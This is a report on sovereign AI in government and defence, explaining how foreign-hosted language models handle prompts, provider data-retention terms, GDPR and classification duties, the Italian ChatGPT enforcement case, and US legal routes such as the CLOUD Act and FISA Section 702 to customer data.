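# Sovereign AI in government and defence: limits on foreign-hosted language models and whether local ones can replace them

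## What a hosted language model is and what makes it foreign

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Ministries and armed forces want to use such models to summarise files, draft letters and search their own records. The strongest models come from a handful of American companies, which keep them on machines they choose and sell access over the internet. A government that buys this access sends its documents to a company subject to another country's law, and comes to rely on a service that the company or the company's government could withdraw. The usual name for the alternative is sovereign AI, a state's ability to run, change, replace and switch off the AI it relies on without the consent of another state or a company.

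Europe already depends heavily on foreign AI. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch interior ministry, reports that the Dutch government mostly uses American generative AI, as far as anyone knows. It cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, in which American developers made 39% of the language models released since 2025, Chinese developers a little over 37%, and European developers 8%.

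Suppose a ministry wants a language model to draft a public leaflet, summarise welfare case files, and summarise restricted military logistics reports. An official could use the same chat window for all three and notice no difference, but each job would send different text outside the ministry.

### One request, from the screen to the data centre and back

When an official uploads a welfare file to a chat application and asks for a one-page summary, the application first assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the model will work from. It contains the question, the file, and usually some standing instructions that the official never sees. If the ministry has connected its own databases, the software also searches them and adds the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt must also include the earlier part of the conversation, because the model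 retains nothing between requests. Microsoft, whose cloud service hosts OpenAI's models among others, calls them "stateless". So either the application sends the whole exchange again each time, or the provider stores it.

The application then encrypts the prompt and sends it to the provider, so anyone who intercepts it on the way cannot read it. The prompt is decrypted on the provider's side because the model has to process the text itself. Sometimes another company does the decrypting. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the American network firm Cloudflare for this at its American and European addresses.

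Software on the provider's machines now splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 3,000-word case file comes to roughly 4,000 tokens, and providers generally charge by the token. The model combines these tokens, represented as numbers, with its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Automatic filters check the prompt and the answer for harmful content, and the provider sends the answer back to the official's screen.

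The weights stay fixed during inference, as van der Weide and colleagues explain, so the model does not learn from the welfare file while summarising it. A provider could still save the file and train a later model on it, and only the contract prevents this. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data from its programming interface (API, which other software uses to reach a model) unless the customer opts in, and Microsoft makes a similar promise.

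During the request, then, the provider has the question, the file, any retrieved passages and the answer in readable form. What it keeps afterwards depends on its terms. OpenAI's terms for its API come to roughly this:

| Material | What OpenAI keeps by default | Under "zero data retention" |
|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | A copy in abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days | No copy in those logs |
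| Uploaded files | The file, until the customer deletes it | No change |
| Conversations that OpenAI stores for the customer | The conversation, until the customer deletes it | No change |
| Account, billing and usage data | Records that OpenAI may hold outside the customer's chosen region | No change |

Zero data retention requires OpenAI's approval, and even then the company keeps images that its filters flag as possible child abuse material. Microsoft keeps less by default. If its systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, mostly by other software and sometimes by Microsoft employees. For models that run in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. A customer can apply to turn off the storage and human review, though automated review may continue.

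Providers want copies of prompts and outputs because some misuse shows up only across many requests, for instance when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. For this reason Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began on 9 June 2026 to keep the prompts and outputs of its strongest models for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this also applied to customers who had zero-retention agreements and to those who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Regulated businesses objected. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by early September the company had retreated and was letting eligible customers use its new general-access model with zero retention until it had built a system that stores the monitoring data in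 the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI had previewed a comparable system two weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A ministry might welcome the outcome, but Anthropic introduced and relaxed the rule within three months, and a ministry that had built its work on the strongest model could only have waited to hear which version applied to it.

### Weights, and who holds them

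A model's weights are stored in a large file, and modern models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which takes far less computing than training it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), small language models run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers.

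Van der Weide and colleagues describe a spectrum of openness, based on how much of a model its developer releases. At one end are closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus, which customers can use only through an API. Anyone can download, run and adapt open-weight models such as Llama 4 and Mistral 7B, but their developers don't release the training data. A few models, including the Swiss model Apertus, come with their training data and code as well, which in principle is enough for an outsider to rebuild them. Sales brochures may use "open source" for any of the open kinds, so the Dutch researchers advise governments to set their own working definition.

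A closed model normally runs only where its developer allows, so a ministry can choose only among those places. The reasons are as much commercial as technical. The weights are the developer's product, and a customer with a copy could run the model without paying, pass it on, or strip out its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Developers therefore keep the weights to themselves or share them with a few large cloud companies under contract. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, without any contact with OpenAI's services, and Anthropic offers its strongest models on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some developers will also install a closed model on a customer's premises, but on their own terms.

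With an open-weight model, the request can follow the same path without leaving the organisation's own infrastructure. The Dutch Ministry of Defence has run its own chatbot, DefGPT, since November 2024. According to *DefGPT*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, staff type a question or upload a file, the system passes it to the model, and the answer appears in the chat window, all on the ministry's internal infrastructure with no connection to the internet. The ministry stores chats temporarily and then deletes them. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

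This is an American model used without an American service, so it is not "foreign-hosted" as the term is used here. A foreign-hosted model is one run by a provider that answers to another country's law, wherever its servers are. The reverse also occurs. A public body can use a model from the French company Mistral through Microsoft's cloud, and van der Weide and colleagues point out that the model is then European while the platform is American.

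### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Cases like these are confusing because people use "sovereign" for at least four different things: where the data sit, whose law reaches the provider, who operates the system, and who controls the technology. A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. The European Commission (2026) draws similar distinctions when it buys cloud services, scoring suppliers on 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal, data, operational and technological sovereignty.

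The location of the data is the easiest aspect to guarantee. Data residency is a provider's promise to store or process data in a named country or region, but a provider may store data in one place and process it in another. OpenAI offers customers in the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan regional storage but not regional processing, so a British ministry could have its welfare files stored in Britain while inference on them took place elsewhere. With Microsoft's "Global" deployments, stored data stay in the customer's chosen geography, but Microsoft may process prompts wherever it runs the model.

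Where data is stored does not settle which countries' laws apply to the provider. On 10 June 2025, for example, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard two Microsoft France executives, whom the French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The inquiry asked about data that schools, town halls and other public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, a central purchasing agency. The data was held in the EU, but Carniaux said he could not guarantee under oath that it would never go to the American authorities without explicit French agreement, as PPC Land and heise online's *Not sovereign* reported. Microsoft has to comply with a valid American order because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, covers data that companies under US jurisdiction hold abroad. Carniaux's testimony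 is not evidence that any French data has been sent to the US, and Microsoft maintains that no European company has been affected in recent years.

Zero data retention does not change this either. A provider that keeps no copy has less to hand over, but Willing notes that other information from the exchange can remain subject to the provider's infrastructure and jurisdiction.

A system's operator is the organisation whose staff install the updates, hold the administrator passwords and can restart the service. European Cloud (2026) summarises the Commission's operational category as the ability to run, maintain and develop services independently of foreign control. A data centre on national soil run by a foreign company's engineers would not meet this standard, but DefGPT does.

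Who controls the technology is harder to answer with a yes or no. In *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues assessed the German federal administration's language-model projects by whether the state can switch to alternatives, shape the systems it uses and influence its suppliers. Most of the projects run open models from outside Europe on the administration's own hardware, and the researchers found that staff could replace the model with low to moderate effort or had several good enough models to choose from. They rated the risk as manageable, partly because the tools only support staff, so the administration could keep working if they failed. They still listed the models as a weak point and recommended that Germany consider developing an open one of its own. DefGPT is in the same position. Nobody can withdraw the ministry's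 copy of gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training sources, and OpenAI or one of its rivals will decide whether to release a better open-weight successor.

### From bans to approved tools

Public bodies first worried about chatbots because staff were typing official information into services their employers did not control, not because the services were foreign. On 29 September 2023 the US Space Force barred its personnel from using web-based generative AI, including American tools such as ChatGPT, on government computers without formal approval. It cited "data aggregation risks", according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (2023). The service described the order as a temporary pause, and Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that it affected at least 500 people.

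The Netherlands reached a similar position that December. A quick survey of eight government organisations, including the defence ministry and the tax authority, had found many civil servants already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2023) told parliament that government organisations could in principle not use tools without a contract where they risked breaking the law, though it said this was not a categorical ban. Without a contract, the state could make no agreement about what happened to the data, and a provider might use prompts to adjust its model, so that sensitive information could come out later. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to 20 million people, had a stricter rule. Its staff "must not attempt to access public AI applications (such as ChatGPT)" on departmental business, according to the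 policy that Fortune (2024) quoted in February.

These bans did not reduce demand, and governments began to supply tools themselves. DefGPT was introduced in November 2024. In April 2025 the Dutch government gave civil servants more room to use generative AI, as Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025) announced. That November, eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants in total committed to Vlam-chat, an assistant for writing, summarising and translating. It is to run on European language models in a government data centre, according to Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025). A contract with a commercial provider would have met most of the objections raised in 2023, but this plan also addresses a concern about dependence that the Dutch letter of 2023 hardly mentioned.

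A public body choosing a model starts with its own data, because different rules apply to a leaflet, a welfare file and a military logistics report. It then considers who abroad could demand the data or cut off the service. The answers determine how much independence each job requires, which limits where the model may run. The body needs to answer further questions only for jobs that have to run locally: whether an open-weight model does the job well enough, whose weights to use, what the hardware costs, and how to keep the system secure and lawful. A leaflet meant for publication may need little of this, while a military logistics report will probably need all of it.

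## Finding out which rules apply to the data

Before choosing a model for any of its three jobs, the ministry must examine the text it will put in the prompt. If the text identifies people, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally applies. If a police force or prosecutor is using the text to investigate or prosecute a crime, a separate set of EU rules replaces the GDPR. If the author has marked the text as secret, classification rules limit which computers may hold it.

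| Job | What the prompt contains | Rules that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the leaflet | Text that the ministry will publish | The ministry's own rules on approved tools, and copyright |
| Summarising welfare files | Names, incomes, diagnoses, family circumstances | The GDPR and national social security law |
| Summarising logistics reports | Stocks, routes, dates and some soldiers' names | Secrecy rules, and national data protection law for the names |

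The categories overlap. A logistics report may include the drivers' names, and an official writing the leaflet may paste a real claimant's letter into the prompt, which would bring the leaflet under the same rules as the welfare files.

Without such a letter, the leaflet needs little legal work, but staff still can't use any tool they like. In Bavaria, administrative rules require a public body to approve an AI writing assistant before its staff use it. The state's data protection commissioner, the BayLfD, adds that the body must assess the tool appropriately and, where necessary, reduce the risks. Copyright may matter too. *Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (Krenn, Moser and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Austrian government on a possible federal language model, points out that a system copies documents when it retrieves them and adds them to a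 prompt. The ministry therefore needs a licence or a copyright exception. Austrian law has an exception for official works, which would cover much of the material for a leaflet, but probably not a newspaper article on the same subject.

### What the GDPR requires for the welfare files

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The ministry decides to summarise the files and chooses the tool, so it is the controller wherever the model runs. A processor is a company or agency that handles the data for the controller, on its instructions. OpenAI is a processor when it summarises a file under a contract with the ministry, but a controller when it gathers text from the web to train its own models. If a processor trained models on the ministry's files without instructions to do so, it would become a controller for that use, and the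 ministry would have to explain how it had let this happen.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis from the list in Article 6 of the GDPR. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Krenn and colleagues note that public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. They need a legal obligation or a public task based in EU or national law. For welfare files, that law will usually be the social security statute under which the ministry decides claims.

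The ministry must also state a purpose for processing the data and keep to it. Krenn and colleagues are certain that generative AI and document retrieval change how an authority processes data. Software converts the files into numerical form and stores them in a database that it can search by meaning. It is harder to say whether the purpose changes as well, and there is hardly any case law. Summarising a file in order to decide the claim it belongs to probably stays within the original purpose. Loading ten years of files so that staff can look for patterns across claimants probably does not, and the ministry would have to justify it separately.

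Health data need a second justification, as do data on ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most likely exception here covers social security and social protection, and it applies only if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. Consent is a poor substitute, because a claimant who depends on the ministry for income cannot easily refuse.

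People also have a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right could matter even when software only summarises a file and a caseworker decides. Krenn and colleagues warn that the EU Court of Justice has blurred the line between supporting a decision and taking it. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the court ruled that an automatically produced score can itself be the decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. Although a summary isn't a score, a ministry would come close to the SCHUFA situation if its software added "claim appears unfounded" and an overworked caseworker read nothing else. It would do better to leave recommendations out of the summary and keep the original file one click away.

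If an outside company runs the model, Article 28 requires a contract with it as processor. Under the contract the company must

- act only on the ministry's documented instructions,
- bind its staff to confidentiality and secure the data,
- bring in further processors only with the ministry's authorisation,
- help the ministry with its own duties and submit to audits, and
- delete or return the data at the end.

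These clauses affect details that an official might mistake for technical settings. For instance, a copy kept for 30 days in an abuse-monitoring log must comply with the ministry's deletion instructions. A network firm that decrypts prompts on the provider's behalf is another processor, and the ministry needs to know about it. If data leave the European Economic Area, the GDPR's transfer rules also apply, which raises the question of who abroad can demand the data.

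The ministry and its processor must both protect the data in proportion to the risk. For welfare files, this means at least encryption, access limited to the caseworkers concerned and a record of who opened which file. If a breach could harm people, the ministry has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the data protection authority.

Finally, if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the ministry must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. The GDPR names the large-scale processing of health data as an example, so a ministry-wide summariser for welfare files will almost certainly need an assessment. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. For the summariser, the risks include a summary that leaves out a disability,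 an income figure that the model invents, and a search that shows one claimant's details in another's file. The ministry could have caseworkers check samples of summaries against the files, and apply the files' access rights to the search. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the ministry must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

The ministry also does the routine work of adding the system to its record of processing activities and telling claimants about it. A claimant who asks for her data can normally expect to see the summaries too, because a summary about her is personal data, like her file.

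### Police files

Some welfare files lead to fraud investigations. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies when police, prosecutors and other authorities with the power to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes process personal data for those purposes. An ordinary check on whether a claimant has reported her income stays under the GDPR. If the ministry then passes the file to a prosecutor, the prosecutor's work on it falls under the directive. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

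Many duties resemble those in the GDPR, including a processor contract and an impact assessment, but several are stricter or more specific. The authority may process health and other sensitive data only where strictly necessary. As far as possible, it must distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. Its automated systems must log who consulted or disclosed data. A language model could easily undo the distinction between facts and assessments by restating a neighbour's suspicion as fact in a summary. In a police file, that error would also be a legal problem.

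### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Personal data may be in the model as well as in the prompt. Some models can reproduce passages of their training text, including details about real people. A ministry that downloads such a model may be processing those people's data even before any official uploads a file.

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether AI models trained on personal data count as anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that not all of them do, and that national authorities must assess each case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by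 accident. The authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by showing that they limited the personal data they collected, made people in the data harder to identify, or tested the model against extraction attacks.

Before a ministry uses another developer's model, it should check that the developer did not break the law in training it, unless the model is anonymous. The EDPB expects the check to cover the source of the data and any finding of an infringement by an authority or court, in more detail where the use is riskier. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, and unlawful training should not affect its later use. The prompts remain personal data either way. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating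 to AI model development* that the opinion does not cover automated decisions, impact assessments or sensitive data such as health records. These gaps matter for the welfare job.

Authorities disagree about whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. Krenn and colleagues report that under current Austrian case law, unlawful processing at the start makes the later processing unlawful too. The German federal data protection commissioner wrote in a December 2025 guide for public authorities that the illegality does not automatically carry over, and that an authority can lawfully use an unlawfully trained model if it made the necessary enquiries beforehand. Krenn and colleagues expect that only the EU Court of Justice will settle this, and see a considerable legal risk until it does.

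The enquiries are difficult. For example, a ministry that runs gpt-oss-120b cannot trace where the model's personal data came from, because the developer keeps the training sources secret. The ministry can at least look for findings against the developer.

Meanwhile the EDPB has been rethinking anonymity in general in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), dated 7 July. The draft follows a ruling by the EU Court of Justice in a dispute over comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. As Sidley explained in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

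Under this approach, short, standardised welfare records may count as anonymous in a foreign provider's hands once a ministry has removed the names. With full case files, a provider could often still identify someone from the dates, diagnoses, addresses and unusual family events. The data would also remain personal for the ministry, which can always match them to the originals. The same reasoning may complicate local hosting, since someone who holds a model's weights has more ways to extract training data than someone who can only send queries. A model could therefore be anonymous for the customer of a hosted service but not for a ministry that has downloaded it. This is only an inference from the draft and the 2024 opinion, and no court has tested it.

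### The Italian case against ChatGPT

The most prominent attempt to enforce these rules against a developer began in Italy. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI promised, among other things, a form letting people in the EU refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

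The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) lists the alleged breaches. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to

- report the March 2023 breach,
- show that it had identified a legal basis before training its models,
- inform people properly,
- check users' ages, and
- run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

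The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but before it issued the fine. The Garante argued that it had kept only the infringements that were already over by then and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction, citing a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending cases move to the new lead authority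 and noting that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She did not examine the other grounds of appeal, so she did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

The legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court's reasoning is wrong and has serious consequences. They say the court never showed how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, so possibly no authority can now punish the breaches around ChatGPT's launch. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could escape every pending fine by opening an office in one EU country. The court's answer is that the lead authority continues the case, but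 that would avoid the gap only if the Irish authority has the power to do so.

The Garante could still appeal after the March ruling, but no appeal seems to have become public. The Garante has removed the decision from its website "temporarily", according to its notice under the title *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*. Until the annulment, the decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). An official who makes the check that the EDPB recommends will therefore find no valid ruling in the Italian case on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The 2023 ban shows a more practical risk. The Garante stopped ChatGPT within ten days of an incident, and an Italian office that relied on it would have had to do without it for weeks.

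### Logistics reports and military secrecy

The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security (Article 2(2)(a)), or to what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy (Article 2(2)(b)). The EU Court of Justice reads the national security exclusion narrowly. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, it held that an activity is not exempt merely because a state carries it out. A defence ministry's payroll, for instance, is not exempt just because it covers soldiers.

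National law may extend the GDPR to activities that the regulation itself excludes. The BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's policy on AI, treats the GDPR as applicable to the armed forces despite Article 2(2)(b), because the German data protection act extends it to them, though the act allows other laws to make exceptions. So if a German logistics report names the drivers, data protection duties apply as well as the secrecy rules.

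The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The BMVg wants its project teams to decide as early as possible whether the exemption applies, and to record the decision. It considers the Act's disclosure duties hard to reconcile with secrecy and worries that the documentation duties would slow the forces down. A general office assistant that drafts letters as well as summarising logistics reports might not qualify for the exemption, because its use might not count as "exclusively" military.

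For the logistics reports, classification matters more than any of this. Whoever writes a document marks it according to the harm its disclosure could do, and the marking determines who may read it and on which systems. Germany has four grades, and the lowest, *VS – Nur für den Dienstgebrauch* (VS-NfD, "for official use only"), is the usual one for sensitive routine material. The EU and NATO each have an equivalent.

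| Grade | Harm from disclosure | Who may read it | What the computer system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS-NfD (Germany) | Could be disadvantageous to Germany or one of its states | People who need it for their work and have had instruction; no security vetting | Formal release for classified use; approval by the BSI, the federal IT security office, for products with certain security functions, such as encryption |
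| EU RESTRICTED | Could be disadvantageous to the EU or a member state | People who need it for their work and have had a briefing; no security clearance | Security accreditation; approved encryption products |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Would be detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness | People who need it for their work; no security clearance | Security accreditation under NATO rules; approved encryption products |

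Before a system handles classified text, a designated security authority must accredit it. The authority examines the system's equipment, software, connections and procedures, and accepts the remaining risk. A provider's contractual promise is not a substitute for accreditation. With a hosted model, the authority also has to accredit the provider's machines, administrators and logs as part of the system, and an ordinary commercial service on the open internet has not been accredited. Approved encryption doesn't remove this requirement, because it protects the text only on its way to the provider.

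None of these grades in itself rules out a foreign model. An American or Chinese open-weight model can run on an accredited system if the security authority accepts it, though whether it should depends on trust in the weights. The markings do affect everything the system produces. A summary of a restricted report is normally restricted too, as are the chat history and the search database. A large collection of restricted reports may need a higher grade than any one of them, since together they could show where an army is building up supplies. If the ministry trained a model further on the reports, a cautious security officer would also classify the resulting weights, for the same reason that the EDPB won't assume trained models are anonymous.

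### What changes when the ministry runs the model itself

Local hosting removes some of these duties. If the model runs on the ministry's own machines and its own staff operate it, there is no processor and so no need for a processor contract. Krenn and colleagues add that the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply if the data stay on the premises and nobody outside the European Economic Area can access them. A maintenance contract that lets an engineer outside the area log in to the server may therefore make the transfer rules apply.

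| Duty for the welfare files | Foreign-hosted service | Ministry's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, purpose and conditions for health data | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment, records and information for claimants | Yes | Yes |
| Check on how the developer trained the model | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Processor contract | Yes | No, unless another body operates the machines |
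| Transfer rules | Yes, if data leave the European Economic Area or someone outside can access them | No, if nobody outside can access the data |
| Security | The ministry and the provider | The ministry alone |

"Another body" includes other parts of the state. Krenn and colleagues consider running an Austrian federal model at the BRZ, the federal computing centre. The BRZ is a state-owned company, so a ministry that sent it welfare files would still need a contract or another binding legal arrangement with it, even if the files stayed in Austria.

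Local hosting can also add duties under the AI Act. Krenn and colleagues explain that a public body using an existing AI system is normally its deployer, with lighter obligations. A body that licenses a model and builds it into its own software becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on duties that would otherwise fall to a supplier. The extent of those duties depends on how risky the use is.

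Hosting a model locally does not make the law simple. In the German federal administration, teams on the mostly local projects that Wachsmann and colleagues studied described the legal rules on AI as too complicated. The rules delayed development and required extensive legal expertise, and legal uncertainty made authorities less willing to share their systems with one another. If each ministry has to repeat the legal work for its own copy of much the same tool, local hosting will cost more than an estimate based on hardware alone.

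## Finding out who can demand the data

A processor contract binds a provider to the ministry's instructions, but the provider must also obey the courts and agencies of its own country. If an American court orders it to hand over a welfare file, the contract with the ministry is no defence. Several legal routes give access to text that an American provider holds, and the ministry would not always find out when one was used.

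| Route | Who uses it | What a court checks | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal warrant, which the CLOUD Act extends to data abroad | Police and prosecutors | Probable cause that a particular account contains evidence of a particular crime | The provider may tell the customer unless a judge orders secrecy |
| Section 702 directive | Intelligence agencies | The agencies' general procedures, once a year | Normally nothing |
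| Individual foreign-intelligence order | Intelligence agencies | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Normally nothing |
| Preservation order in a lawsuit | Anyone suing the provider | Whether the data could be evidence | Usually a good deal, since such orders tend to be public |

### Criminal investigations and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators wanted the emails of a Microsoft customer they suspected of drug trafficking. A judge found probable cause and issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that governs when providers must disclose their customers' messages. Microsoft handed over the account details, which it kept in the United States, but not the emails, which it kept in Dublin. It agreed that it could open the emails from the United States but argued that the law did not apply abroad. The trial court held Microsoft in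 contempt, but an appeals court sided with the company in 2016, according to *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The government appealed to the Supreme Court. In March 2018, less than a month after the hearing, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. Investigators obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and the Supreme Court declared the case moot.

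The sentence that ended the dispute is now in the U.S. Code under the title *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It requires a provider to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It applies to companies that carry messages and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. The provider of a hosted language model seems to fit the second description, since it processes the customer's text on its machines.

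*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that the Act does not define the phrase in its title, though the Act's reach depends on it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper defending the Act, refers to an international convention on cybercrime, under which a company controls data abroad if it can freely produce them from within the country that wants them. Microsoft could do this with the Dublin emails. The answer is less clear if a European subsidiary holds the data and the American parent's staff cannot access them. The department calls this a "fact-dependent inquiry", so a ministry should ask who can technically retrieve its data as well as who owns the company.

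Suppose American prosecutors suspect that a welfare claimant is laundering money through a bank in New York. To get her file from the ministry's AI provider, they must

1. show that the provider is subject to American jurisdiction, which is easy if it is an American company,
2. swear to a judge that there is probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a specific crime,
3. describe the data they want, since a warrant may not authorise a general search of the ministry's records, and
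4. serve the warrant on the provider, which retrieves the data from wherever it has stored them.

Zero retention may leave the provider with nothing to hand over except account and billing records.

The department advises prosecutors to go to the customer first if this is practical and does not compromise the investigation. Here the customer is the ministry, which could refer them to the treaty procedure for legal assistance between states. If they go to the provider instead, a judge can forbid it to tell the ministry, for example because a suspect might flee or destroy evidence. Under department policy, such an order should generally last no more than a year.

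According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1986 law sometimes lets investigators use a subpoena or a lesser court order instead of a warrant, with notice to the customer, to get messages older than 180 days or material that a company holds only for storage or processing. Prompts could fall into the second group. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored emails, and the department has generally sought one for content since then, but the statute itself still has the lower standard.

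### How a provider can object

A provider that obeys an American warrant for a European ministry's data may break European law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify handing over personal data. The EU recognises such orders only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider facing such a conflict can ask the court to cancel or change the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the target is neither an American nor a US resident and that disclosure could break a foreign law. The court then weighs the interests of both countries. But the provider can do this only if the foreign country has signed a data-sharing agreement under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. The EU opened talks in 2019 and does not appear to have concluded them.

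Providers in other cases must rely on comity, the older principle that courts show some respect for foreign law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company can generally escape an American obligation this way only if it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and is still likely to face severe sanctions abroad. European regulators therefore have some indirect influence, because if regulators rarely fine companies for obeying foreign orders, a provider will struggle to convince an American judge that severe sanctions are likely.

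Because of these rules, Carniaux could not guarantee to the French Senate in June 2025 that the American authorities would never obtain French public data. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported his answer as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Microsoft says it refers investigators to the customer and contests orders it considers unfounded. Neither practice protects the data against a valid order, and any other American provider would have had to give the Senate the same answer.

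### Section 702 and the intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers for foreign intelligence rather than criminal investigation. Foreign intelligence includes information about other governments that bears on US defence or foreign policy, which might cover a military logistics report but would rarely cover a welfare file.

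Under an ordinary FISA order, the government must convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the agencies choose the targets themselves. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching what they collect. If the court approves, the government can direct providers to cooperate for up to a year. Agencies designate targets by phone number or email address, and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that information from the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

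Because the court's orders are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether any agency has used Section 702 to obtain prompts from an AI company. The legal category of companies that must cooperate is broad, and Congress expanded it in 2024.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, and that the court can still hold a provider in contempt for ignoring an order to comply. The court approved the latest authorisations on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, so collection can continue until March 2027.

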